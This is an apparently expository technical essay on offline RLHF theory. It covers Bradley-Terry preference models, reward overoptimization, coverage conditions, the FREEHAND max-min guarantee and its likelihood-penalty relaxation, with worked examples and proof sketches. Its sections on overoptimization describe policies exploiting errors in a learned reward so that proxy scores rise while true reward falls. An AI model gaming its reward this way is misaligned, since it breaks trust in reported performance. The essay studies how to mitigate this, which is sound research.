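# Which pessimism guarantees survive tractable relaxations of max-min RLHF

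## Learning from a fixed set of preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models using people's judgements about which of two answers is better. Developers fit a reward model (a function that scores answers) to these judgements, then train the language model to give answers that score highly. In the offline version, developers cannot collect more judgements once training has begun, so they cannot resolve any uncertainty that the existing judgements leave.

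Max-min RLHF handles that uncertainty by assuming the worst. It considers every scoring function that fits the judgements nearly as well as the best one does. It rates each candidate model by the lowest score that any of these functions gives it, then picks the candidate with the highest rating. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) proved that this procedure yields a model nearly as good as any other model that the judgements cover, but remarked that the search is computationally hard in general. Anyone training a real language model therefore uses an easier procedure, and the proof may or may not apply to it.

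### What comparisons determine

A prompt x is the text a user supplies, and a response a is the text the model returns. A policy π assigns each prompt a probability distribution over responses, written π(a|x), so a language model is a policy. Training starts from a reference policy π_ref, usually a model that developers have fine-tuned on good example answers. The data are N comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two responses and a label for the one the annotator preferred. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a one-step decision problem (an "offline contextual bandit"), with the prompt as the situation and the whole response as a single action.

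Getting from labels to rewards takes an assumption about how people choose. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It posits a true reward r*(x, a) that nobody observes, and sets

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r*(x, a) − r*(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Beyond that the curve is nearly flat. Gaps of 6 and 7 correspond to 99.8% and 99.9%, so it takes many labels to tell them apart. The guarantees will contain a large constant because of this flatness.

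The formula depends only on the difference between two rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no probabilities, so no amount of comparison data can detect the shift. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two reward functions equivalent when they differ only by a function of the prompt, and show that equivalent functions produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy.

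Comparisons cannot identify a constant added to every reward, and this matters when estimating how uncertain a policy's value is. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) gives a small example. Two responses have feature vectors (1, 1) and (1, 0), and the reward is a weighted sum of the features. Comparing the responses gives information about the second feature's weight but none about the first's. The uncertainty about either response's reward can therefore be arbitrarily large, while the uncertainty about their difference shrinks normally. A pessimistic method that used raw rewards would face this large uncertainty for every policy. The fix is to subtract the reward of a fixed baseline policy and judge every candidate by the difference.

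### Fitting a reward, then a policy

The usual way to fit the reward is maximum likelihood: choose the function r that makes the observed labels most probable. Writing a⁺ for the preferred response and a⁻ for the rejected one, that means minimizing

L(r) = −average over the data of log σ(r(x, a⁺) − r(x, a⁻)).

A reward function r that gives all responses the same score has a loss of log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls as r scores preferred responses higher relative to rejected ones.

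The second step trains a policy to maximize

E[r(x, a)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL divergence is the average, over responses from π, of the log ratio between π's probability and π_ref's. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π moves weight onto responses that are improbable under π_ref. The KL weight β sets the price of moving. This problem has an exact solution,

π(a|x) = π_ref(a|x) · exp(r(x, a)/β) / Z(x),

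where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. With β = 1, one extra unit of reward multiplies a response's odds by about 2.7. With β = 0.1 it multiplies them by about 22,000, so a small error in the reward can decide what the model does. Computing Z(x) would mean summing over all possible responses, and so developers usually approximate the solution with a reinforcement learning algorithm.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, merges the two steps. Solving the formula above for the reward gives r(x, a) = β log[π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)] + β log Z(x), and the Z term, which depends only on the prompt, cancels in every comparison. Substituting this into the likelihood loss leaves a loss on the policy alone:

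L_DPO(π) = −average of log σ( β log[π(a⁺|x)/π_ref(a⁺|x)] − β log[π(a⁻|x)/π_ref(a⁻|x)] ).

Minimizing it trains the policy directly, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning loop.

### Overoptimization

Overoptimization means raising the learned reward while the true reward stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it with a large "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. They trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's labels and optimized policies against the proxies. The gold score rose at first and then declined. More comparisons gave better gold scores and less of a decline, although below roughly 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely improved on chance. Adding a KL penalty acted much like stopping training early, in that it did not improve the gold score attainable at a given divergence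 from the starting policy. They caution that the KL result may be sensitive to hyperparameters.

Overoptimization also occurs without an explicit reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve Gao and colleagues fitted for reinforcement learning also describes DPO-type methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score.

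Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, put the attainable gain in true reward over the reference policy at roughly √min(log M, K), for M comparisons and a KL budget of K. Past K ≈ log M, moving further from the reference policy brings no more gain and risks overoptimization. They derive this in a stylized model with independent Gaussian rewards and test it with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The fits are good, though for the smallest proxies the experiments cannot clearly distinguish √log M from log M.

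A fitted reward is too high for some responses and too low for others. These errors would tend to cancel if a policy were chosen independently of the fit. But a policy trained to maximize the fitted reward favours responses with high fitted scores, and some of those scores are high only because of error. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) call this spurious correlation in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, since the policy and the error both depend on the same data.

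Their illustration uses numerical ratings instead of comparisons, and we can add specific numbers to it. Suppose one response has a true reward of 1 and 10,000 ratings, while ten others each have a true reward of 0 and one rating. The noise in each rating has standard deviation 1. The estimate for the good response is accurate to about 0.01. Each bad response has a 16% chance of scoring above 1 by luck, and the chance that at least one of the ten does so is about 82%. A rule that picks the response with the highest average rating will therefore usually pick a bad one, even though every estimate is unbiased.

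With comparisons it can be worse, because a response that never appears in the data has no estimate. Liu and colleagues describe three responses a, b and c with true rewards 1, 0.5 and 0, and a dataset with one comparison, in which a beat b. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. Any policy that never produces b and sometimes produces a minimizes the DPO loss, regardless of how often it produces c. One such policy produces a half the time and c half the time. Its expected true reward is 0.5, against 0.675 for the reference policy that training started from.

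This problem can persist even with large samples. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four responses in which the policy that maximizes the fitted reward stays at least 0.1 below the best policy in expectation for every sample size above one. A pessimistic policy trained on the same data closes the gap.

### Covering everything, or covering one good policy

J(π) denotes the expected true reward of a policy π. The suboptimality of a learned policy π̂ against a target policy π_t is J(π_t) − J(π̂), which is negative if π̂ is better. The target is often the optimal policy, but it can be any policy one would be content to match. Liu and colleagues leave the KL penalty out of this measure even though their algorithm contains one, which seems right if one cares about the true reward.

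Now let V(π) be whatever estimate of a policy's value the method maximizes. Both J and V are relative to the same baseline policy, which drops out of the gap. Then

J(π_t) − J(π̂) = [J(π_t) − V(π_t)] + [V(π_t) − V(π̂)] + [V(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The middle bracket is at most zero, because π̂ maximizes V. That leaves the underestimate at the target, J(π_t) − V(π_t), and the overestimate at the learned policy, V(π̂) − J(π̂).

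If V comes from the best-fitting reward, the main danger is overestimating the learned policy's value. That policy could be almost anything, including one that puts all its weight on responses with hardly any data. Ruling out a large overestimate in advance requires full coverage, meaning data good enough to evaluate every policy that might score highest. Jin and colleagues point out that assumptions of this kind often fail in practice. Language models have an enormous space of possible responses, so it is hard to see how full coverage could hold for them without strong assumptions about how rewards generalize.

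Pessimism means judging a policy by a low estimate of its value that the data still allow, so that uncertainty counts against it. Suppose V(π) is the lowest value of π under any reward function in the confidence set, which is a set of reward functions compatible with the data. If the true reward is in that set, V(π̂) cannot exceed the true value J(π̂), whichever policy π̂ is selected. The bound then depends only on how much V underestimates the target policy's value, and that depends only on how well the data determine the target's reward relative to the baseline's. Poor data about other policies do not weaken the bound, because those policies get low scores, and if one is selected anyway, its true value is at least as high as its score.

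Pessimism needs data that cover one good policy, a condition known as single-policy coverage. This target policy does not have to be known in advance, because it appears only in the analysis and not in the algorithm. The data also need not contain the target's exact responses if the class of reward functions is restricted enough for comparisons of other responses to determine how good the target's are. The coverage coefficient C is larger when the data cover the target less well, and infinite when they do not cover it at all. If the data cover only mediocre policies, the guarantee is only that the learned policy competes with those.

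### Rates, and what to ask of a relaxation

For exact max-min optimization the bound on the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Half the error costs four times the data, and a tenth of the error costs a hundred times. If 10,000 comparisons guarantee a gap of at most 0.2, a guarantee of 0.1 takes 40,000. Under a slower rate such as N^(−1/4), halving the error would take sixteen times the data, or 160,000 comparisons. Zhu and colleagues and Zhan and colleagues both prove lower bounds of order 1/√N, so in the worst case no method can improve on that rate, and the most one can ask of a relaxation is to keep it. (The √log M law of Aouad and colleagues does not contradict any of this. It concerns the gain over the reference policy, which keeps creeping upward as more data make better responses identifiable, and not the distance to a fixed target.)

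A relaxation changes V, or changes how thoroughly one searches for it, and either change can break the argument above at a different point. Four questions locate the break:

- How fast does the bound on the gap shrink with N? A relaxation can keep 1/√N, slow it down, or leave an error that no amount of data removes.
- Does the bound depend on coverage only through C for the one target policy? A method can have a fine rate in N and still require full coverage, in which case it has lost what pessimism was for. It can also stay with one policy but grow faster in C.
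- What happens if the inner minimization, the search for the worst reward function for a given policy, is only approximate? A search that stops early returns a value above the true minimum. V(π̂) may then exceed J(π̂), and the overestimate that pessimism was supposed to exclude comes back.
- Which constants does one have to know to run the method as the proof prescribes? The size of the confidence set, or whatever replaces it, typically depends on how rich the class of reward functions is, and some methods also need the range of the true reward. In practice people tune such settings by trial, and the theorem may have nothing to say about the value they end up with.

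## The guarantee of exact worst-case optimization

Zhan and colleagues call their version of max-min RLHF FREEHAND. They state it for annotators' comparisons of whole sequences of states and actions. For a language model, such a sequence is a prompt followed by the tokens of one response, so the results carry over to comparisons of complete responses. The proof is short, and each step relies on a different part of the algorithm.

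### The algorithm

FREEHAND needs the N comparisons, a class R of candidate reward functions (for instance, every function that a given neural network can represent), a baseline policy π_base and a number ζ. It has three steps:

1. Find the function r̂ in R with the highest log-likelihood on the comparisons.
2. Keep every function in R whose log-likelihood is within ζ of that. With L for the average likelihood loss, the confidence set is R_ζ = { r in R : N·L(r) ≤ N·L(r̂) + ζ }.
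3. Return the policy π̂ that maximizes V(π) = min over r in R_ζ of ( E_π[r(x, a)] − E_π_base[r(x, a)] ).

The radius ζ is a margin in total, not average, log-likelihood. With ζ = 2, a reward function is kept if it makes the observed labels at most e² ≈ 7.4 times less probable than the best fit does, for any number of comparisons N. A wrong reward function loses more total log-likelihood with every comparison it predicts badly, so a fixed margin excludes more functions as N grows.

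The third step takes the minimum over reward functions separately for each policy. The reward function that is worst for one policy may assign a fairly high value to another.

### Three responses, one of them never shown

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, a, b and c. Annotators compared a with b 100 times and preferred a 73 times. They never saw c. The baseline policy always returns b, and R contains every assignment of rewards between 0 and 3.

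The likelihood depends only on the gap g = r(a) − r(b):

log-likelihood(g) = 73·log σ(g) + 27·log σ(−g).

It peaks where σ(g) = 0.73, which is at g = log(73/27) ≈ 0.99, and its value there is −58.3. With ζ = 2 the confidence set contains every gap with a log-likelihood of at least −60.3. Those are the gaps between about 0.56 and 1.46, and they correspond to annotators preferring a between 64% and 81% of the time. (For a single unknown gap, ζ = 2 gives roughly the usual 95% confidence interval.)

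The likelihood does not depend on the reward of c. Rewards of 0.99, 0 and 3 for a, b and c fit the labels equally as well as rewards of 2.99, 2 and 0. Maximizing the first set of rewards would lead to choosing c, while maximizing the second would lead to choosing a.

Under max-min optimization the choice is clear:

- Always returning a has a worst case of g = 0.56, so V = 0.56.
- Always returning b is the baseline itself, so V = 0.
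- Always returning c has its worst case when c is worth 0 and b is worth as much as possible. Since a must be at least 0.56 above b and cannot exceed 3, b can be worth at most 2.44, so V = −2.44.

Mixing does not improve the worst-case value V, because the same assignment, (3, 2.44, 0), is the worst case for both a and c. A policy that returns them with probabilities p_a and p_c therefore has V = 0.56·p_a − 2.44·p_c. This is largest at p_a = 1, so FREEHAND returns a.

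c may really be the best of the three, in which case the algorithm has missed it. More comparisons of a with b would not help. Near its peak the log-likelihood is close to a parabola, so the interval for g extends about √(2ζ/(N·p(1 − p))) to each side, where p = 0.73 is the observed preference rate. That is 0.45 for 100 comparisons and would be 0.045 for 10,000 with the same preference rate, but the value of always returning c would still be below −2.

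The result also depends on the radius ζ. A reward gap of zero has a log-likelihood of −69.3, which is 11 below the maximum. If ζ is above 11, the confidence set therefore contains reward functions that rank a below b, and FREEHAND returns the baseline despite the 73 labels in favour of a.

### The theorem

The guarantee rests on four assumptions. Annotators choose according to P(a preferred to b) = Φ(r*(x, a) − r*(x, b)) for a known increasing function Φ, which is the logistic function σ in the Bradley-Terry model. The true reward r* belongs to R, an assumption known as realizability. Every function in R takes values between 0 and r_max. And the comparisons are independent, with the two responses coming independently from fixed distributions μ₀ and μ₁. (In general one also has to know how actions change the state. With text this is trivial, because each token simply joins the text before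 it.)

The bound contains three quantities that need exact definitions.

The first is the coverage coefficient C. Write Δ_r(a, b) for the reward gap r(x, a) − r(x, b), and Δ* for the true gap. For a target policy π_t,

C = sup over r in R of E[Δ*(a, b) − Δ_r(a, b)] / √E_data[(Δ*(a, b) − Δ_r(a, b))²],

or zero if that is negative. In the numerator a comes from the target policy and b from the baseline, so the numerator is the amount by which r underestimates the target's advantage over the baseline. The denominator is the root-mean-square error of r on pairs like those in the data. C is finite if no function in R can get the data right, or very nearly right, while badly underestimating the target.

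In the example, C = 1 when the target always returns a, because the target and the baseline form the pair that annotators compared. When the target always returns c, a function can have the correct gap between a and b and still give c too low a value. The numerator is then positive and the denominator is zero, so C is infinite.

C depends on the class R as well as on the data. If R contains every possible function and the baseline is μ₁, C can be as large as √C_tr, where C_tr is the largest ratio of a response's probability under the target to its probability under μ₀. This ratio can grow exponentially with response length. If the target gives each of 100 tokens only 1.1 times the probability that μ₀ gives it, the ratio for the whole response is about 14,000. A restricted class can have a much smaller C, because a function in it that is wrong about the target's responses will usually also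 be wrong about some responses in the data.

The slope constant is κ = 1 / (smallest slope of Φ between −r_max and r_max). For the logistic function, κ equals 2 + e^(r_max) + e^(−r_max), so it grows exponentially with the reward range.

The last quantity, M, measures how rich the class is. For a finite class, M can be the number of functions in it. For an infinite class, M is the bracketing number, which is the smallest number of brackets needed to enclose the preference probabilities of every function in R. A bracket is a pair of functions, one above the other and at most 1/N apart. If the reward is a weighted sum of d features, log M is d times a logarithmic factor.

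Now set ζ = c₁·log(M/δ). With probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π_t) − J(π̂) ≤ c₂·C·κ·√( log(M/δ) / N ),

where c₁ and c₂ are universal constants. Getting within ε of the target therefore takes on the order of C²κ²·log(M/δ)/ε² comparisons. The random events in the proof do not involve the target, so the bound holds for all targets at once.

### Why the bound holds

The proof begins by showing that the confidence set contains r*. Fix some other function r, and for each comparison take the ratio of the probability that r gives the observed label to the probability that r* gives it. Labels really do follow r*, so the expected ratio is

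sum over labels o of P_r*(o) · P_r(o)/P_r*(o) = sum over labels o of P_r(o) = 1.

The comparisons are independent, so the product of all N ratios also has expectation 1. By Markov's inequality, the product exceeds M/δ with probability at most δ/M. Adding these probabilities over the M functions shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no function's log-likelihood exceeds that of r* by more than log(M/δ). This includes r̂, so r* is in the set if ζ is at least log(M/δ). For 1,000 candidate functions and δ = 0.05, this threshold is 9.9 for any N.

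For infinite classes, Zhan and colleagues apply the same argument to the upper function of each bracket. An upper function is not quite a probability distribution, since its values can sum to as much as 1 + 1/N. This only changes the constant, because (1 + 1/N)^N is less than e.

This part of the proof uses realizability, the preference model, independence and a large enough radius, but not coverage. If no single function in R describes how annotators choose, R contains no true reward to keep, and the rest of the proof fails.

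The next step is to show that every function in the set predicts the data well. Each member's log-likelihood is at most ζ below that of r̂, and r̂ fits at least as well as r*, so each member's log-likelihood is also at most ζ below that of r*. A standard result on maximum likelihood then bounds the mean squared error in preference probabilities by a term of order (ζ + log(M/δ))/N, which is of order log(M/δ)/N for the prescribed ζ.

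What the theorem needs, however, is a bound on errors in rewards. If two reward gaps both lie between −r_max and r_max, the mean value theorem gives

|Δ_r − Δ*| ≤ κ · |P_r − P_r*|.

The root-mean-square error in reward gaps is therefore at most a constant times κ·√(log(M/δ)/N). This conversion uses the bounded range and is the only source of κ. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) traces the exponential factor in online guarantees to the same conversion and notes that the factor reflects a worst case in which the two compared responses have very different rewards. Its remedy is to change which responses are compared, which is not possible with a fixed dataset.

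The bound can be quite loose. In the three-response example, the curve has a slope of about 0.2 at the fitted gap, so an error in the preference rate becomes a reward error about five times as large. The theorem uses κ ≈ 22 because a gap of 3 is possible in principle. When rewards add up over many steps, r_max can grow with the number of steps, and κ grows exponentially with r_max. Zhan and colleagues avoid this exponential growth in a variant where annotators compare single actions, but that variant needs further assumptions about the data and how clearly the best action stands out.

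The last part of the proof uses the exact minimum. Since r* is in the confidence set, V(π̂) cannot exceed J(π̂), with J measured relative to the baseline, as V is. What remains is the underestimate at the target, which *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes as the general price of maximizing a lower confidence bound:

J(π_t) − J(π̂) ≤ J(π_t) − V(π_t).

By the definition of C, the right-hand side is at most C times the root-mean-square error, on the data, of the target's worst reward function. The previous step bounded that error, and multiplying that bound by C gives the theorem.

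The inner minimization has to be exact only for the learned policy, to ensure that V(π̂) does not exceed J(π̂). For the target policy, any function in the set would do, since all of them predict well on the data. Errors in the outer maximization matter less, because stopping the policy search ε short of the best V only adds ε to the bound.

The guarantee also requires that one can evaluate every policy under every candidate in the set. This is always possible when the candidates are reward functions, because one can average the reward over the policy's responses. It may be impossible when they are value functions, which only give the reward that the best continuation would earn. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) constructs problems with just four candidate value functions and data that cover the optimal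 policy to within a constant factor, in which the number of samples needed can still be made arbitrarily large.

Their construction starts with a choice between two moves. The safe move leads to a decision whose best option appears in the data, and the risky move leads to one whose best option does not. The best continuation is worth the same after either move, so the value functions for the two moves differ only by a tiny immediate reward. A small, valid confidence set is therefore not enough by itself.

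### No worse than the baseline

The baseline's value relative to itself is zero under every reward function, so V(π_base) = 0. The learned policy maximizes V, so V(π̂) ≥ 0. Since V never exceeds the true value, the learned policy is at least as good as the baseline in true reward.

This result needs only the first and last parts of the proof. N, C and κ do not appear in it, so it holds for small datasets. It also holds for any radius ζ above the prescribed one, though too large a ζ can make it trivial. In the example, any ζ above 11 gives back the baseline. If ζ is too small, the set may not contain r*, and then neither guarantee applies.

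Zhan and colleagues recommend setting the baseline to the distribution that produced one of the two responses in each comparison. The learned policy is then at least as good as that distribution. In practice, the baseline's average reward has to be estimated from samples, which adds an error of order √(log(1/δ)/N).

### Whole responses or single steps

Because C_tr can be so large for long responses, a milder measure would be preferable. Ordinary offline reinforcement learning, where a reward follows each step, often uses step-level coverage, which compares how often the target and the data take each action in each state. Zhan and colleagues prove that step-level coverage is not enough when people judge whole sequences.

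A two-token version of their construction shows why. Each token is p or q, and every response in the data is either pq or qp, with equal frequency. In each position p and q both appear half the time, so at the level of single tokens the data cover every response to within a factor of 2. The true reward could give one point for every p or one point for every q. In both cases pq and qp are worth 1, so annotators comparing them choose at random, and the labels carry no information about which reward is the true one.

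The best response is pp in one case and qq in the other, and it is worth 2. Whichever response a learner picks, its two possible rewards add up to 2, while the two optimal rewards add up to 4. In at least one of the cases the learner therefore falls short by 1 or more, however many comparisons there are. (The paper states that whole-sequence coverage can be exponentially worse than step-level coverage. The example in its proof actually makes the whole-sequence coefficient infinite, as here, where pp and qq never occur.)

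A second lower bound concerns the rate. Suppose the good response appears only once in every C_tr draws. Then only about N/C_tr of the comparisons are informative about it, too few to detect a reward gap much smaller than √(C_tr/N). No method can do better in the worst case, and FREEHAND's bound has the same dependence on C_tr and N when R is unrestricted. A better rate may be possible when R is restricted.

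Later work has found more favourable conditions. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) studies sequences generated by running a policy. According to *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), the 2025 paper shows how to convert scores for whole sequences into rewards for single steps, with an overhead that depends on step-level coverage of one target policy.

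The two-token example seems to fall outside that setting. Its state never changes, so a policy that chose tokens based only on the state and the position would choose them independently and would sometimes produce pp. But I don't expect the improvement to help much with language models, because the state before each token is all the text so far, and covering the last token in its state already means covering the whole response.

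### Linear rewards

Zhu and colleagues study the case where the reward is a weighted sum of known features, r(x, a) = θ·φ(x, a). In this case, the inner minimum has an explicit formula. For a language model, the features would typically be the outputs of a pretrained model with its last layer removed, and only the weights θ would be learned.

What the comparisons say about θ depends on the differences between the features of the two responses. Let

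Σ = average over the data of (φ(x, a₁) − φ(x, a₀))(φ(x, a₁) − φ(x, a₀))ᵀ.

For a direction u in feature space, uᵀΣu is large if compared responses often differ along u, and zero if they never do. The error of the maximum likelihood estimate θ̂, measured in the norm that Σ + λI defines, is with high probability at most a radius f of order

√( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²N) + λB² ).

Here γ is the smallest slope of the preference curve, so it plays the role of 1/κ. B bounds the length of θ, and λ is a small positive number that keeps the matrix invertible. The confidence set contains all θ within f of θ̂ in this norm, so it is an ellipsoid that is short in directions the data cover well and long in the others.

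A policy enters only through the vector u(π), its average features minus those of the baseline. Minimizing u(π)·θ over the ellipsoid gives

V(π) = u(π)·θ̂ − f·√( u(π)ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹u(π) ).

The first term is the estimated value, and the second is a penalty for relying on directions that the data cover badly. (The formula ignores the bound on the length of θ. This can only lower V, so V remains a valid lower bound.)

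In the three-response example, each response can have its own feature. With λ = 0.01, the square root is about 1 for always returning a and about 12 for always returning c, and the value for c grows without limit as λ shrinks. Having annotators compare c with a would change this, even without direct comparisons of c with b, because the gap between c and b is the sum of the gap between c and a and the gap between a and b. Zhu and colleagues note that λ = 0 is allowed whenever chains of comparisons connect all the responses.

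The resulting guarantee has the same form as FREEHAND's, with the square root at the target policy in place of C. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, restate it for an arbitrary target and an arbitrary baseline:

J(π_t) − J(π̂) ≤ 2f·√( u(π_t)ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹u(π_t) ).

The factor 2 arises because the true θ and the worst θ can lie on opposite sides of θ̂, each at distance f. Their version works with any estimate of θ that has a valid error bound f, including estimates from corrupted labels or labels randomized for privacy. For the policy that simply maximizes the estimated reward, their bound is 2‖θ̂ − θ*‖, an ordinary distance that counts errors in every direction, including those that don't affect the target.

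Zhan and colleagues show that their theorem recovers the linear result up to logarithmic factors, so moving to general reward classes barely weakens the statistical guarantee.

### Where the computation becomes hard

In every case, the outer problem maximizes a concave function, because a policy's value under a fixed reward function is linear in its response probabilities and a minimum of linear functions is concave. If one could compute V and its worst-case reward functions exactly, and the responses were few enough to list, finding the best policy would be a standard convex problem.

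With linear rewards, the inner problem is manageable too. The ellipsoid gives a formula for the minimum, and even FREEHAND's own confidence set is convex, because the likelihood loss is convex in θ. With a finite list of reward functions, one can check each of them.

For neural reward models, the likelihood loss is not convex in the weights, and the set of weights within ζ of the best fit has no simple description. Finding the worst reward function for a policy means training a network to score that policy as low as possible against the baseline while still fitting the comparisons almost optimally, and the answer changes whenever the policy does. With 100,000 comparisons and ζ = 10, the network's average loss must be within 0.0001 of the minimum, which nobody knows exactly for a neural network. The last part of the proof also requires that no worse function exists, and failing to find one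 does not prove this.

Zhu and colleagues warn that their algorithm may not be possible to implement directly when the reward is a neural network. Zhan and colleagues call the planning step of FREEHAND computationally hard in general. In an appendix, they replace the likelihood constraint with a penalty, which gradient methods can handle.

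## Replacing the confidence set with a likelihood penalty

FREEHAND's confidence set has a sharp edge: a reward function just inside it counts fully, and one just outside doesn't count at all. A penalty removes the edge. The inner minimization then covers the whole class R, and a reward function that fits the comparisons badly has its poor fit added to the policy's value. In their appendix, Zhan and colleagues write the inner problem this way:

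min over r in R of ( E_π[r(x, a)] − E_π_base[r(x, a)] + w·N·L(r) ),

where w is a positive multiplier on the total loss N·L(r).

The penalized version is much easier to work with because one response from the policy, one from the baseline and one comparison from the dataset give an unbiased estimate of the reward network's gradient, without requiring anyone to know how close the network is to the best possible fit. The idea comes from ordinary offline reinforcement learning, where Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes had relaxed another confidence-set algorithm in the same way and got good results on standard benchmarks. Zhan and colleagues expect the approach to carry over to RLHF, but they prove nothing about the penalized version. Liu and colleagues point out that its data requirements were unknown, and they prove a bound for a closely related algorithm.

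### The penalized objective

Liu and colleagues use the average loss and put the weight on the value instead. Their policy maximizes

min over r in R of { η·( E_π[r(x, a)] − E_π_base[r(x, a)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) ) + L(r) }.

Dividing by η and subtracting the constant L(r̂)/η does not change which policy comes out on top. We can therefore write the estimate that the method maximizes as

V(π) = min over r in R of ( E_π[r(x, a)] − E_π_base[r(x, a)] + (L(r) − L(r̂))/η ) − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref).

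The term (L(r) − L(r̂))/η penalizes a reward function r for fitting worse than the best fit r̂. When the pessimism coefficient η is large, this penalty is small, so the minimum can be at reward functions that fit badly and give the policy a low value. The KL term is included because it later allows the whole problem to reduce to a DPO loss plus an imitation loss, but the bound below holds without it.

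Papers weight the value and likelihood terms differently, so their coefficients need converting before they can be compared. The multiplier w in FREEHAND's appendix equals 1/(ηN). *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues, 2024) adds α times the value of the best policy to the total loss, so α = ηN.

### The three responses again

In the earlier example, annotators preferred a to b in 73 of 100 comparisons and never saw c. Rewards lie between 0 and 3, the baseline always returns b, and β is zero for now.

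For the policy that always returns a, the inner problem is to minimize g + L(g)/η over the reward gap g between a and b. The derivative of L(g) is σ(g) − 0.73, so the minimum is at

σ(g) = 0.73 − η.

The penalty lowers the observed preference rate by η. With η = 0.094, the rate drops to 0.636 and the gap drops from 0.99 to 0.56, the lower end of the confidence set with ζ = 2.

That match holds for the policy that always returns a, but not for every policy. If a policy returns a with probability p and b otherwise, its value is p·g, and the condition becomes σ(g) = 0.73 − pη. A policy whose value depends less on the gap therefore has a milder worst case. The table gives, for each policy, the radius ζ that would produce the same worst-case gap.

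| Policy | Worst-case gap g | Implied radius | V with ζ = 2 | V with η = 0.094 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | 0.56 | 2.0 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| a and b equally often | 0.77 | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Always b (baseline) | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always c | 0.56 | 2.0 | −2.44 | −2.23 |

Always returning c has the same implied radius as always returning a because its value also changes one for one with g. Its worst case is c at 0, a at 3 and b at 3 − g. Both methods choose a.

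The penalized values are higher because they include the penalty. The penalty for a reward function inside the confidence set is at most ζ/(ηN), which is 0.21 here, so the penalized value can exceed the constrained one by at most 0.21. Including the penalty also means that V is no longer a true lower bound. If the real gap between a and b is 0.6, which is well inside the confidence set, then always returning a is worth 0.6, but V is 0.77.

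Since c never appears in the data, any positive η rules it out. Ruling out a response that appears rarely takes a larger η. Suppose annotators compare c with b once, and c happens to win. The best-fitting reward function now gives c the highest reward possible. With η = 0.094, the learned policy returns a 96% of the time and c 4% of the time. With η = 0.001, it always returns c based on that single label, because even the worst-case gap between c and b is then about 2.2.

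### The bound and its derivation

The proof by Liu and colleagues keeps FREEHAND's assumptions about the reward class and coverage of the target, with Bradley-Terry as the preference model. It uses no confidence-set radius, so no step requires r* to be inside a set smaller than R.

As before, the gap to the target is at most the overestimate at the learned policy plus the underestimate at the target. J is again relative to the baseline. Because r* is one of the candidates in the inner minimization,

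V(π̂) − J(π̂) ≤ (L(r*) − L(r̂))/η − β·KL(π̂ ‖ π_ref).

This difference was at most zero with an exact confidence set, but it can be positive with the likelihood penalty because r* usually fits the sample slightly worse than r̂ does.

Let S(r) be the amount by which a reward function r underestimates the target's advantage over the baseline. The underestimate at the target is

J(π_t) − V(π_t) = max over r in R of ( S(r) − (L(r) − L(r̂))/η ) + β·KL(π_t ‖ π_ref).

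Adding the two, L(r̂) cancels. Dropping the learned policy's own KL term, which only helps, leaves

J(π_t) − J(π̂) ≤ max over r in R of ( S(r) + (L(r*) − L(r))/η ) + β·KL(π_t ‖ π_ref).

So a reward function can do damage only if it badly underestimates the target while fitting the data about as well as r*. The rest of the proof shows that a reward function can do both only to a limited extent.

The argument resembles the one that put r* in the confidence set, but with square roots. For a fixed r, take the square root of the ratio between the probability that r gives to the observed label and the probability that r* gives to it. Its expected value is

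sum over labels o of √( P_r(o)·P_r*(o) ) = 1 − H²,

where H² is the squared Hellinger distance, half the sum of (√P_r(o) − √P_r*(o))². It is zero when the two functions make the same prediction. Multiplying over N independent comparisons gives an expectation of at most e^(−N·E[H²]). Markov's inequality and a sum over M candidate functions then show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every r in the class satisfies

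L(r*) − L(r) ≤ −2·E[H²] + 2·log(M/δ)/N.

A function that predicts badly therefore has a higher loss than r*, up to noise of order 1/N. For infinite classes, Liu and colleagues let M be a covering number, which is the number of functions needed for every member of R to be within 1/(6(1 + e^(r_max))N) of one of them at every response. This changes the 2 in the noise term to 3.

Next, they convert errors in preference probabilities into errors in rewards. Let D be the root-mean-square error of r's reward gaps on the data, and let κ′ = (1 + e^(r_max))². Their version of the slope argument gives

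L(r*) − L(r) ≤ −2D²/κ′² + 3·log(M/δ)/N.

By the definition of C, S(r) is at most C·D. The quantity to maximize is now C·D − 2D²/(ηκ′²), which rises and then falls as D grows. Its maximum is ηκ′²C²/8, at D = ηκ′²C/4. This gives the bound for any η:

J(π_t) − J(π̂) ≤ ηκ′²C²/8 + 3·log(M/δ)/(ηN) + β·KL(π_t ‖ π_ref).

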